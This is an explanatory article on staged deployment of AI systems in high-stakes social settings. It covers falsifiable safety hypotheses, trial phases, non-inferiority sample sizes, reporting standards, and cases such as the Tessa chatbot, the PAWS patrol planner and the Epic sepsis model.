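# Staged Deployment and Testing of AI Systems in High-Stakes Social Settings

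## What staged deployment is and where the idea comes from

Staged deployment means introducing an AI system step by step. The people responsible for the system state in advance what results would show it to be unsafe or useless, test for them on a small scale, and expand its use only while it keeps passing. The method matters most where AI helps decide whether people get things they cannot easily do without, such as a prescription, a welfare payment, a referral to a specialist, or a call from a health worker.

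Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders, is an example of what can go wrong. Researchers built it with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, and limited it to prewritten answers. Randomised trials found it effective under controlled conditions, according to *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, an evaluation of another chatbot for the same audience. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that let it compose new answers. The next spring NEDA closed its helpline and promoted Tessa in its place. Nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline in a year, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled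 with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and run a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories a day. NEDA took the chatbot down less than 24 hours after she sent in screenshots.

NEDA and Cass disagree about who approved the change, but either way, the public was using a different version from the one the researchers had studied. If Cass had first given the new feature to a few dozen users and asked specialists to read every conversation, the specialists would probably have found the fault, since a plain opening question was enough to trigger it. Far fewer people would then have received the advice.

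### A cycle of four steps

*How to Design AI for Social Good* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) presents staged deployment as a general rule for social projects. It defines AI for social good as AI designed and deployed to prevent, reduce or resolve problems that harm human life or the natural world, or to enable "socially preferable" developments. The last part of this definition is broad enough to cover almost any popular product.

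Floridi and colleagues argue that an organisation should trust a system only if it will very probably do good, or at least no harm. Nobody can establish this completely, because that would require testing the system in every situation where it will be used, which would mean already using it everywhere. But a test can expose a failure. Floridi and colleagues therefore ask developers to name critical requirements, which are conditions, such as safety, that the system must meet to be allowed to operate. These requirements must be falsifiable, as the philosopher Karl Popper demanded of scientific theories, so developers have to specify what observation would count against them. For Tessa, a requirement might have been that it never recommends a calorie deficit in 500 conversations with specialists posing as patients.

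A difficulty remains. Some hazards appear only when real people use a system, yet developers should let real people use it only if that is safe. The cycle is a way round this:

1. Make the most critical requirements falsifiable.
2. Test them in safe, protected contexts.
3. If a small set of suitable contexts has not disproved them, test in wider and wider contexts, or test less critical requirements as well.
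4. Throughout, stand ready to halt or modify the deployment as soon as hazardous or unwanted effects appear.

Passing a test earns the system a harder test and nothing more.

Floridi and colleagues derived the cycle from a review of existing projects. Between October 2018 and May 2019 they searched five databases, assembled 27 successful and unsuccessful cases, and picked the seven they considered most representative. From this review they drew seven factors for good design, the first of which is "falsifiability and incremental deployment". But they chose the seven cases partly "for their potentiality to corroborate the essential factors", so the cases can illustrate the factors but are a weak test of them. Their appendix also links the first factor to only one of the seven cases, a system for planning anti-poaching patrols. The cycle is therefore supported mainly by its reasoning, which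 is strong, and much less by evidence that projects did better because they followed it.

The cycle also doesn't specify how small the first context should be, how much wider the next should be, or how bad a result must be before anyone stops. Drug developers and software engineers had already answered similar questions in their own fields.

### The comparison with drug trials

A new drug goes through numbered phases of testing, each with more people than the last. *Step 3*, a public guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the usual size of each phase. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) matched each phase to a counterpart for medical AI.

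| Phase | Drug trial | Share of drugs that move on | Counterpart for medical AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 people, several months: safe dose, acute side effects | about 70% | Setting alarm thresholds, testing whether users understand the output |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients, up to 2 years: side effects, early signs of efficacy | about 33% | Use by the intended users in a medical setting, including pilots |
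| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients, 1 to 4 years: benefit, rarer side effects | about 25–30% | Randomised trial of effects on patients |
| 4 | Several thousand patients, after approval | – | Watching for decline in performance |

Based on these shares, only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. The number of participants grows with each phase because rare harms are hard to detect in small groups. A side effect that affects one person in a thousand has about an 8% chance of appearing at least once in a trial of 80 people, and about a 95% chance in a trial of 3,000. Early phases therefore have a narrower purpose, and the FDA states that phase 2 studies are too small to show whether a drug is beneficial.

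The comparison with drug trials fails when an AI system is updated. A drug that passes phase 3 contains the same molecule ten years later, whereas an AI system may change next month. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, worked out what an old trial can still show about a new version. For example, a trial might compare a hospital system that raises an alarm when a patient's risk score exceeds some threshold with having no alarms. If the developer later raises the threshold, every patient who still triggers an alarm resembles patients who triggered one in the trial, and every patient who no longer does resembles patients who went without. The old data then give a lower bound on the new version's results if the new version is also more precise and two assumptions hold: a more accurate system does not make the same alarm less useful, and clinicians who see no alarm act as if there were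 no system. If the developer lowers the threshold instead, some patients will trigger alarms although no similar patients did in the trial, so the old data cannot show how an alarm would affect them. Data were missing in the same way for Tessa's composed answers, since the researchers had studied only prewritten ones.

Some researchers conclude that the drug model is wrong for AI. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, point out that a randomised trial often takes several years from design to publication, by which time the model may be out of date. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, object to the usual practice of freezing a model before release. They would let systems built on large language models keep learning in use, under continuous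 monitoring. These are arguments against requiring a multi-year trial for each new version, but they are much weaker arguments against staging, because a system that learns in use can learn the wrong things. Floridi and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up offensive language from the Twitter users who wrote to it. Rosenthal and colleagues accept that for surgical robots, or for systems with no human in the loop, the risks of continual learning may outweigh the benefits.

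Park and colleagues add that while a drug acts on the body, a decision tool acts through whoever reads its output, and that person may ignore it or trust it too much. A fair test therefore compares clinicians who use the tool with clinicians who do not, rather than comparing the tool with clinicians.

### The comparison with software releases

Software engineers also release in steps, over hours or days. *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes rolling out a new version to a small subset of users before everyone gets it. The technique is named after the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of gas, which overcame the birds first.

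Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers, describes how to stage a release. Engineers send a small part of the traffic to the new version and the rest to the old one. They compare the two over the same period because a before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the release with the effects of everything else that changed. If the new version's error rate is too far above the old one's, they roll back to the old version. If a new version fails on 20% of the requests it receives, releasing it to everyone causes 20% of all requests to fail, while sending it 5% of the traffic causes 1% to fail.

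Rollback restores the old version of the software, and for most software, little else needs fixing. Someone whose page failed to load can load it again. But a patient who took the wrong dose, or a family that went a month without a welfare payment, is still harmed after the rollback.

Google's calculation also assumes that engineers notice the fault equally fast whether 5% or 100% of users have the new version. That is reasonable for failed page requests, which show up almost at once, but harm to people often surfaces late, which changes the calculation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system handles 1,000 cases a day and gets one in a hundred wrong, that each mistake takes 30 days to surface, and that staff recognise a fault once ten mistakes have surfaced. If the system handles every case from the start, it makes about 310 mistakes before staff recognise the fault. If it handles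 5% of cases, they recognise it around day 50, after about 25 mistakes. Staging prevents most of the harm, but only if the organisation stays at 5% for those 50 days. Two weeks without a reported mistake would be no reason to widen use, because no mistake would have surfaced by then.

### The stages in order

A stage is a period in which a system runs under fixed limits on whom it can affect. A stage gate is the point between two stages at which evidence decides whether deployment widens, pauses or ends. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026), a design for AI-assisted reports on medical scans, makes passage through each gate depend on criteria that the organisation has set beforehand; otherwise a team that has already invested in the system can decide afterwards that whatever it found was good enough. For a social AI system the full sequence runs as follows:

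1. Developers write hypotheses about safety and benefit that a specified observation would count against.
2. They test the system where it can affect nobody, ending with a silent trial, in which it runs on live cases while no one acts on its output.
3. A few professionals start using it on real cases and review what it produces, usually as a pilot.
4. Researchers run a randomised trial, which uses chance to decide who gets the system, to find out what it does to final outcomes such as recovery, death or loss of income.
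5. The organisation widens use in steps, to more people and to more varied places.
6. A stopping rule, fixed in advance and in force from the first real user onwards, specifies which result halts the deployment.
7. After wide deployment, staff monitor for drift, a change in the cases or surroundings that makes the earlier test results out of date.

People use the word "pilot" loosely. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) defines it as an initial, usually smaller deployment that shows whether a system is feasible, whether participants accept it, and what practical obstacles it faces. A pilot's strength is that the team can make changes along the way, but those changes also mean that the data seldom support firm conclusions about the system's benefits.

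In a social setting, unlike in software, rollback means returning to the earlier practice as well as the earlier program, so the earlier practice has to be kept in place. When NEDA withdrew Tessa, for example, it had no helpline to go back to.

Each gate needs its own evidence. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) sets out a plan for medical AI in which success in a silent trial does not by itself justify switching the system on, because a silent trial can show whether the outputs are right but not what people will do with them. Gates can also differ in strictness. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of AI that identifies anatomy during gallbladder surgery, proposes requiring stronger evidence the closer an output comes to an irreversible act.

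### How seldom anyone completes the sequence

Health AI products often finish development with silent trials, pilots or staged rollouts, according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026). Real-world tests appear to be less common in research on agentic AI for social good, meaning systems that plan, coordinate or act towards a goal in fields such as disaster response and public health. In *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026) reviewed 112 such papers from 2015 to 2026 and classed 46 as purely conceptual and 33 as simulation only. Only 28 reported any real-world test, of which 23 were small-scale and 5 were field deployments. A quarter of the papers since 2023 report a test, compared with 28% of earlier ones.

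These counts are approximate. Two language models labelled the papers from titles and abstracts. One of the researchers labelled 50 papers by hand, including many of the hardest, and agreed with each model on this item for 70% of them. The models were also told to choose "conceptual" when an abstract was uninformative, which lowers the count of tests. Even so, if there had been fifty field deployments, labelling errors are unlikely to have reduced the count to five.

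A review of papers misses systems that companies deploy without publishing anything, though some figures are available for medicine. Rosenthal and colleagues cite a study of 521 AI devices with FDA approval, more than 40% of which lacked clinical validation data, and reviews that found 41 randomised trials of machine learning worldwide in 2022 and 86 by 2024. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for monitoring after release. Much of the research therefore ends before real users are involved, and many products reach users without trials or monitoring. Wilder and Zhou partly blame academic incentives, because researchers often treat deployment as the "finish line" and their field does not always demand or reward rigorous checks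 on whether it helped anyone.

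## Writing hypotheses that a system can fail

Before anyone tests a system, its developers need to write down a claim that evidence could contradict. "The system is safe and beneficial" is too vague, because if something goes wrong, the developers can reply that they meant another kind of safety, another group of people or a longer period. To rule out those replies, they have to settle six things in advance.

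As an example with invented figures, suppose a welfare office wants an AI system to decide applications for emergency payments. Caseworkers decide them now, and 2% of applicants qualify for a payment but are refused.

| Part of the claim | The office's choice | Risk if the office leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Everyone who applies at this office, including people who need an interpreter | Staff try the system on easy cases only |
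| Comparison | Caseworkers deciding without the system in the same months | A quiet season looks like an improvement |
| Measure | Wrongful refusals, which reviewers identify without knowing who made the decision | Staff count appeals, which many people never make |
| Time span | 30 days from the application, with undecided cases counting as refusals | Cases that drag on drop out of the count |
| Threshold | Less than 1 percentage point above the caseworkers' rate | Managers call whatever they find acceptable |
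| Action after failure | Caseworkers take back all applications | Managers discuss the result while the system keeps running |

This claim covers safety. The office also needs a separate claim about benefit, for example that applicants receive their money at least five days sooner on average, because a system that helps nobody gives it no reason to accept any extra risk. The threshold in such claims is easy to omit. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, described in the section on first use under human review, has benchmarks but no pass marks.

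### What passing and failing can show

Floridi and colleagues conclude that tests can show a system to be untrustworthy but never trustworthy, because nobody can test it in every situation where people will use it. They add that nobody should regard a system as trustworthy if no possible test could reveal its failure to meet a critical requirement.

A mathematical proof or a computer simulation can cover cases that no field test reaches, but its results hold only under its assumptions. The developers of the anti-poaching system in Floridi and colleagues' review assumed fairly flat ground without serious obstructions. Their software therefore started with a wrong definition of the best patrol route, which they corrected after testing the software in stages in the field.

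The argument works well for requirements that contain the word "never". A single recommendation of a calorie deficit would refute the claim that Tessa never makes one, but 500 conversations without one would not prove it. At the usual 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Among 70,000 users a year, roughly the number who had used the helpline, that would be 420 people. Still, "never trustworthy" is too strong, because Floridi and colleagues' own standard for trust is high probability rather than certainty. 500 conversations without a failure can help to meet that standard, though they are little evidence about conversations of a different kind.

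Most requirements in social settings concern rates, since caseworkers and doctors make mistakes too, and for rates even refutation is uncertain. Suppose the developers claim that their system wrongly refuses 2% of applicants, and a test on 100 people finds five wrongful refusals. If the claim is true, about 5% of such tests will find five or more. Only about one in 30,000 will find ten or more, but no number of wrongful refusals would strictly contradict the claim.

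Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, conceded that this seems at first "an almost insuperable objection" to his account of science. He answered with a methodological rule: scientists agree to neglect extremely small probabilities and treat a hypothesis as refuted when the data would be that improbable under it. Refutation then depends partly on how improbable scientists decide the data must be.

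The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed a theory of testing as a way to decide what to do. Lehmann (1995), in *Neyman's Statistical Philosophy*, traces it to a 1933 paper in which they described tests as "rules of behaviour". The tester fixes in advance which results will lead to which action, and chooses the rule so that wrong actions are rare in the long run. Neyman later wrote that accepting a hypothesis "means only to decide to take action A rather than action B". This suits a stage gate, where the organisation has to widen, pause or stop the deployment whether or not anyone is convinced that the hypothesis is true.

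Lehmann thought Neyman went too far in denying that test results bear on belief, and noted that a paper Neyman co-wrote on galaxies referred to "strong evidence" in its conclusions. Organisations can easily make the same shift, from "the result met our rule for widening deployment" to "the trial proved the system safe". They should report the first statement, which is accurate, along with the rule's error rates.

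Even a clear failure does not show what caused it. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation, because the prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the circumstances. If the welfare system fails its test, the cause may be the model, but it may also be blurred scans of payslips, caseworkers who sign off refusals without reading them, or reviewers who misread the eligibility rules.

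A team can also use Duhem's point as an excuse, since it can always blame a failure on something other than its model. The cause makes no difference to a family that did not get its payment, so the office should act as soon as the system fails and look for the cause afterwards. Staff will need records of which version ran, what data it received and how people used its output to find the cause.

### How many people a safety claim needs

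In Floridi and colleagues' cycle, testing moves to wider contexts if the hypotheses "are not disproven". When a hypothesis is about a rate, a small test will often fail to disprove it even if it is false. Suppose the welfare system wrongly refuses 4% of applicants and caseworkers wrongly refuse 2%. A comparison with 100 people in each group would miss this difference more than 85% of the time, and the office would then go on to the next stage.

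The remedy is for the office to assume at the start that the system is worse than the caseworkers by at least some margin, and to widen use only if the data rule that out. Statisticians call the claim that the system is not worse by that much a non-inferiority hypothesis. The non-inferiority margin is the largest worsening that the office will tolerate, and the office has to set it in advance. With too little data, the system then fails the test instead of passing by default.

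A standard formula gives the number of people, n, that each arm of the trial needs:

n = 2p(1 − p)(z_α + z_β)² / margin²

Here p is the failure rate in both arms if the system is exactly as good as current practice. The value of z_α is 1.96 if the office accepts a 2.5% risk of passing a system that is worse by the full margin. The value of z_β is 0.84 if the office accepts a 20% risk of failing a system that is as good as the caseworkers (80% power). With a failure rate of 2% and a margin of 1 percentage point, n is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 2.80² / 0.01², or about 3,070.

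Suppose the office runs a trial of that size and the caseworkers wrongly refuse 61 people. If the system wrongly refuses 65, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.8 points, which is below the margin, so the system passes. If it wrongly refuses 75, the upper end is about 1.2 points, which is above the margin, so the system fails, even though the observed difference was less than half a point.

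| Margin | Failure rate at the margin | People per arm | Extra failures per 100,000 people at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4% | about 770 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 3% | about 3,070 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 points | 2.5% | about 12,300 | 500 |
| 0.1 points | 2.1% | about 307,000 | 100 |

Halving the margin quadruples the required sample size, because the formula squares the margin. Organisations therefore have a practical reason to choose a wide margin, and a wide margin can sound strict. For example, "within 1 percentage point" allows the system to make almost 50% more wrongful refusals than the caseworkers do. Whether faster payments justify that increase is an ethical question that statistics cannot settle, and the people who would lose payments have the most at stake.

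The formula also assumes that the two true rates are equal. If the system's true rate is 1.5%, about 1,200 people per arm are enough for a margin of 1 point. If the system is slightly worse than the caseworkers, the office needs more than 3,070. An office that compares each updated version only with the one before could pass five in a row that are each almost a point worse, letting the failure rate climb from 2% to nearly 7%. Comparing every version with the original practice prevents this.

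Few trials of AI are large enough for such claims. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, reviewed 73 medical trials with a median of 100 participants. If a trial split 100 people into two equal arms and the failure rate was 2%, it could rule out only rises of roughly 8 points or more. A trial of that size may be enough to study a common outcome, such as whether patients understood a leaflet, but it is far too small to show that a rare harm has not become more frequent. Wilder and Zhou want researchers to work out beforehand what size of effect their trial could detect, because a trial that is too small can waste the effort of the participants and the partner organisation.

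### Measuring the wrong thing

A hypothesis can have all six parts and still test the wrong thing. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help to people with complex needs. It gave each patient a risk score, and those in the top 3% qualified automatically. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, according to the abstract of a 2019 *Science* paper by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, which The Living Library reproduces. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that, among patients the algorithm classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

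The disparity arose because the developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest need but trained the algorithm to predict the cost of care. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

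Suppose a team had checked this algorithm for racial bias by testing the hypothesis that Black and white patients with the same score go on to have similar costs. The algorithm would probably have passed. It failed badly on the hypothesis that Black and white patients with the same score are equally ill. Both tests use the same data and the same algorithm, so the first would still have missed the bias with more patients or a stricter threshold.

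Illness is also a stand-in for benefit. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that such algorithms assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. If the aim is benefit, somebody has to check this assumption too, since some very ill patients may gain little from extra appointments.

Developers often measure a stand-in for the outcome they care about because the data already exist. Wilder and Zhou describe health projects that measure whether people engage with health messages, because effects on health are harder to track. They want researchers to state what evidence connects such a measure to people's welfare, and to consider collecting better data if the connection is weak. The section on randomised trials describes a case in Kenya where the results for clinicians' errors differed from the results for patients.

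A measure can also stop working once people have a reason to influence it. Floridi and colleagues cite the data scientist Rayid Ghani's warning about judging teachers by how many of their students a model rates as at risk. If the model relies heavily on maths grades, a teacher can improve the figure by inflating those grades. Similarly, a welfare office that counted appeals could lower the number by making it harder to appeal.

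### Putting the hypothesis on record

A team that can change its hypothesis after seeing the data can always find one that passes. If a system has no effect and researchers check 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. Advance registration guards against this. Before collecting data, researchers publish a plan that states who can take part, how many people they will recruit, which outcomes they will measure and how they will estimate the effect. The plan also gives critics a definite claim to examine. Popper observed that few people try hard to overthrow their own solutions, but that others will gladly do it for them if the claim is definite enough to criticise.

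Many journals publish field experiments only if the researchers registered them. Wilder and Zhou note that machine-learning conferences have no such requirement, and propose that researchers should at least have to declare whether they registered their experiments.

Medicine has more detailed standards, which cover different documents. SPIRIT-AI, which Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues (2020) set out in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, applies to the protocol, the plan that researchers write before a trial. It builds on an earlier checklist for all trials, under which a protocol has to give:

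- the registration and the hypotheses
- whether the trial tests for superiority or non-inferiority
- each outcome and when researchers will measure it
- the sample size and the assumptions behind it
- any guidelines for stopping early, and who decides.

SPIRIT-AI adds 15 items. Among other things, researchers must state the version of the system, how they will handle poor or missing input data, what expertise users need, how the output will affect decisions, and how they will analyse errors. A team needs these records to find the cause of a failure.

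CONSORT-AI has 14 similar items for reporting a finished trial. DECIDE-AI covers small early studies with real users, such as pilots. Its 17 AI-specific items include any changes to the system during the study, how often users agreed with the system's recommendations, and the apparent causes of significant errors.

These standards govern what researchers disclose. A protocol with a very lax margin complies fully as long as it states the margin. SPIRIT-AI also has no item on what an organisation will do with the system if the trial goes badly, so the welfare office needs another source for the last row of its table.

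Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, checked compliance with CONSORT-AI in 65 trials published after it appeared. The median trial met 90% of all the items, including those that apply to any trial, but compliance was weaker on some items. Ko and colleagues found more of these gaps in trials of generative AI.

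| What the trial report should state | Martindale and colleagues | Ko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the system | 20% | 23% |
| Which input data were eligible | 74% | 4% |
| How researchers handled poor or missing inputs | 63% | 0% |
| Analysis of errors, or a reason for having none | 77% | 36% |
| Whether others can access the system or its code | 42% | 42% |

Part of the difference between the columns comes from scoring. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met if it did not apply, while Ko and colleagues left such cases out and gave credit only when a report covered every part of an item. Ko and colleagues also think some items fit generative AI badly. Researchers can set a minimum resolution for a scan, but a chatbot's user makes up the input on the spot. This partly excuses the zero, though researchers could still report how a chatbot responded to confused or incomplete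 questions. They have no such excuse for leaving out version numbers. That omission matters most for staged deployment because, without version numbers, nobody can tell whether a trial tested the system that an organisation is about to use.

Of the 74 reports in Ko and colleagues' review, only 9 cited CONSORT-AI. Those 9 included 64% of the applicable items, compared with 47% for the rest, although careful researchers may simply be more likely to cite it. Of the 52 journals that published the trials in Martindale and colleagues' review, only two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it.

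The evidence for DECIDE-AI is thinner. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 early studies of AI for glaucoma. On average, the studies reported 30% of the guideline's AI-specific items and 85% of its generic ones, and none cited the guideline. But nine of the 19 were published before the guideline, so the figures reflect the reporting habits it was meant to change more than its effect.

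Registration works only if researchers keep to the plan. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2026) cites a review of 27 studies of medical trials in general, in which the registered and published main outcomes differed in a median of 31% of trials. Researchers also edit the registrations. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (2026) compared early and late versions for 150 trials and found that only 11% of the outcomes in the latest versions were unchanged. Many edits only added detail, but 34% of the outcomes were new, and a fifth of the original ones had disappeared. Anyone who relies on a trial at a stage gate should therefore compare its report with the first registered version.

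Often there is no report to compare. *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* (Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues, 2025) followed 316 registered studies that ended before 2021. Within three years, researchers had disclosed results for 21% of them, and for 36% of the 74 randomised trials. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the search could miss articles that gave the registration number only in the main text. The problem is older than medical AI. Maru and colleagues cite a 2003 study of trials at a Spanish hospital, which found that 31% were published within three years. An organisation that looks up the evidence before adopting a system may still see only a minority of the completed trials, and the missing ones may include those the system failed.

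## Testing before anyone is affected

Once a team has written its hypotheses, it can try to refute them without putting anyone's payment or treatment at risk. It can do this in four ways, listed here from least to most realistic.

| Method | What goes in | What it can rule out | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | An exact description of a program and of a property it must have | Any violation of the property in the cases that the description covers | The description fits the program and the world |
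| Simulation | A model of the setting and of how people in it behave | Failures that are common under the simulated conditions | The model includes everything that matters |
| Replay of past records | Stored cases with known outcomes | Failures that are common in cases like the stored ones | The records are correct, and future cases will resemble them |
| Silent trial | Live cases, whose output staff do not see | Failures that are common in current cases or that come from live data | The output stays hidden, and the trial lasts long enough for outcomes to appear |

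### Proof and simulation

In a formal proof, engineers show mathematically that a program can never do some specified thing. The welfare office might want proof that its software never sends a refusal before a caseworker has signed it. If the software has a limited number of states, a checking program can check them all. A proof is stronger than any number of successful tests because it rules out every failure that its description covers.

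The office most wants to know whether the system refuses people who qualify, but no proof can settle that, because it depends on facts about households. Engineers can prove that the software never refuses anyone whose recorded income is below the limit. Even when that proof is correct, the software turns away a family that qualifies if a clerk types their income as 2,100 instead of 1,200.

Some properties are also hard to define. Floridi and colleagues mention formally verifying that a self-driving car would make the ethically preferable choice, which requires first defining that choice mathematically. Nobody can define good advice exactly either, so for systems built on language models, proofs are more useful for the software around the model. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places formal verification after an AI agent makes a plan but before it acts on it,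 so that software can check the plan against fixed constraints, such as safety rules.

A simulation can handle situations that are too complex for a proof, though it usually samples cases instead of covering all of them. The office could simulate a month in which a flood triples the number of applications, and check whether anyone waits longer than 30 days. If the simulated queue grows too long, the office has found a fault before it affects any applicants. If it doesn't, the real queue still could, because the simulation may have left something out, such as the flood keeping half the caseworkers at home.

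### A patrol planner without hills

PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) is the anti-poaching system in Floridi and colleagues' review whose developers wrongly assumed flat, open ground. Fang, Nguyen and colleagues (2016) describe its faults and the repairs in *PAWS*. To plan rangers' foot patrols, the software divides a park into squares and models patrolling as a game in which rangers commit to a random pattern of patrols and poachers observe the pattern before choosing where to set snares. It then calculates how often rangers should visit each square, given this response.

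Researchers proposed the first version of the patrol-planning system in 2014 without a field test. A three-day test in Uganda that spring and a four-day patrol in Malaysia in November exposed its faults. One route in Uganda crossed a body of water, so the rangers walked around it. A route in Malaysia went north over such a steep change in elevation that the rangers headed north-west instead. The system's model treated the land as flat, so more patrols simulated with that model could not have revealed the problem. Fang and colleagues were surprised that earlier research on game models of patrolling had ignored terrain.

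The first version also set how often each square should be visited without checking whether any set of patrols could achieve those frequencies. Suppose the base camp lies in one of four squares, and each patrol has time to visit only one of the other three. The chances of covering those three squares cannot add up to more than 100%, so a plan that gives each square a 50% chance is impossible. The model also treated animal numbers as known and fixed, and it could not produce detailed routes for a large park.

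The researchers went on patrol with the local team and then rebuilt the system. They divided each one-kilometre square into pieces 50 metres across and drew a "street map" of ridgelines, streams and river banks, which animals, poachers and rangers all use. The new version measures distance by effort, so on gentle slopes each kilometre of climbing counts as eight extra kilometres on the flat. Routes never use slopes steeper than 30 degrees. Some routes still crossed a mountaintop, went a short way down the other side and came back up. Rangers would have skipped the descent, so the researchers let routes turn round at the top.

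On 130 km of patrols with the new version of PAWS, rangers found 0.86 signs of human activity per kilometre, compared with 0.57 on 625 km of earlier patrols. Fang and colleagues concede that the comparison is not fair, because the earlier patrols were surveying tigers. They still describe the signs as proof that PAWS is effective. That claim is too strong, because signs per kilometre measure what patrols find, and the paper has no figures on whether poachers killed fewer animals.

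Later tests were better designed. According to Save the Elephants' *PAWS anti-poaching AI predicts where illegal hunters will show up next*, rangers in the Ugandan park spent six months patrolling areas of high and low predicted risk without knowing which was which. This matters because people who expect snares may search harder. The rangers found more snares where the predicted risk was higher, but the result may not carry over to other parks. Researchers visiting a reserve in Belize found illegal logging and poaching with guns, but no snares, according to a field report from SMART, whose patrol-recording software supplies PAWS with data.

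### Replaying past records

Developers can replay past records by running the system on old cases and comparing its output with what happened. They can get through years of cases quickly, and real records contain oddities that nobody would think to simulate.

However, records contain only what somebody noticed. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) describes a ranger in Cambodia in 2019 pulling a leopard snare, made of thin wire, out of the brush beside a forest road. The Harvard researcher Lily Xu was watching and had not been able to see it. If the ranger had missed it too, the records would have listed the place as free of snares, and a replay would have counted a correct warning about that place as a mistake.

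Records also show only what followed from the decision staff made. If caseworkers refused an applicant, no file shows how the family would have fared with the money. *AI as an intervention* recommends a partial remedy called off-policy evaluation. In one common form, researchers pick out past cases in which staff did what the system would have recommended, and weight them to represent everyone. This fails if staff never made that choice for similar people. Chen and Oberst ran into the same problem with lowered alarm thresholds.

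A replay can also credit a system for information that arrived too late to be useful. This problem contributed to a well-known failure in American hospitals.

### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's extreme response to an infection damages its organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a model that gave each patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

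Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only about 12% involved sepsis. The alerts also added little to what doctors already knew, since they identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

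Both sets of figures came from past records, so that method alone does not explain the gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could therefore raise the score, and a test on past records could count the higher score as a successful prediction. The Michigan team discarded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh called Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical use, but he did not accuse the company of a wrong analysis.

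Results for the sepsis model varied widely elsewhere, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in the outside tests cited by *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* covers five of Epic's models, including one that predicts missed appointments, and concludes that they did worse in outside tests than in the company's own.

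In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The second version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. But the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or face far too many alerts. Even with thresholds fitted to each health system, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

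### Why most alerts can be wrong

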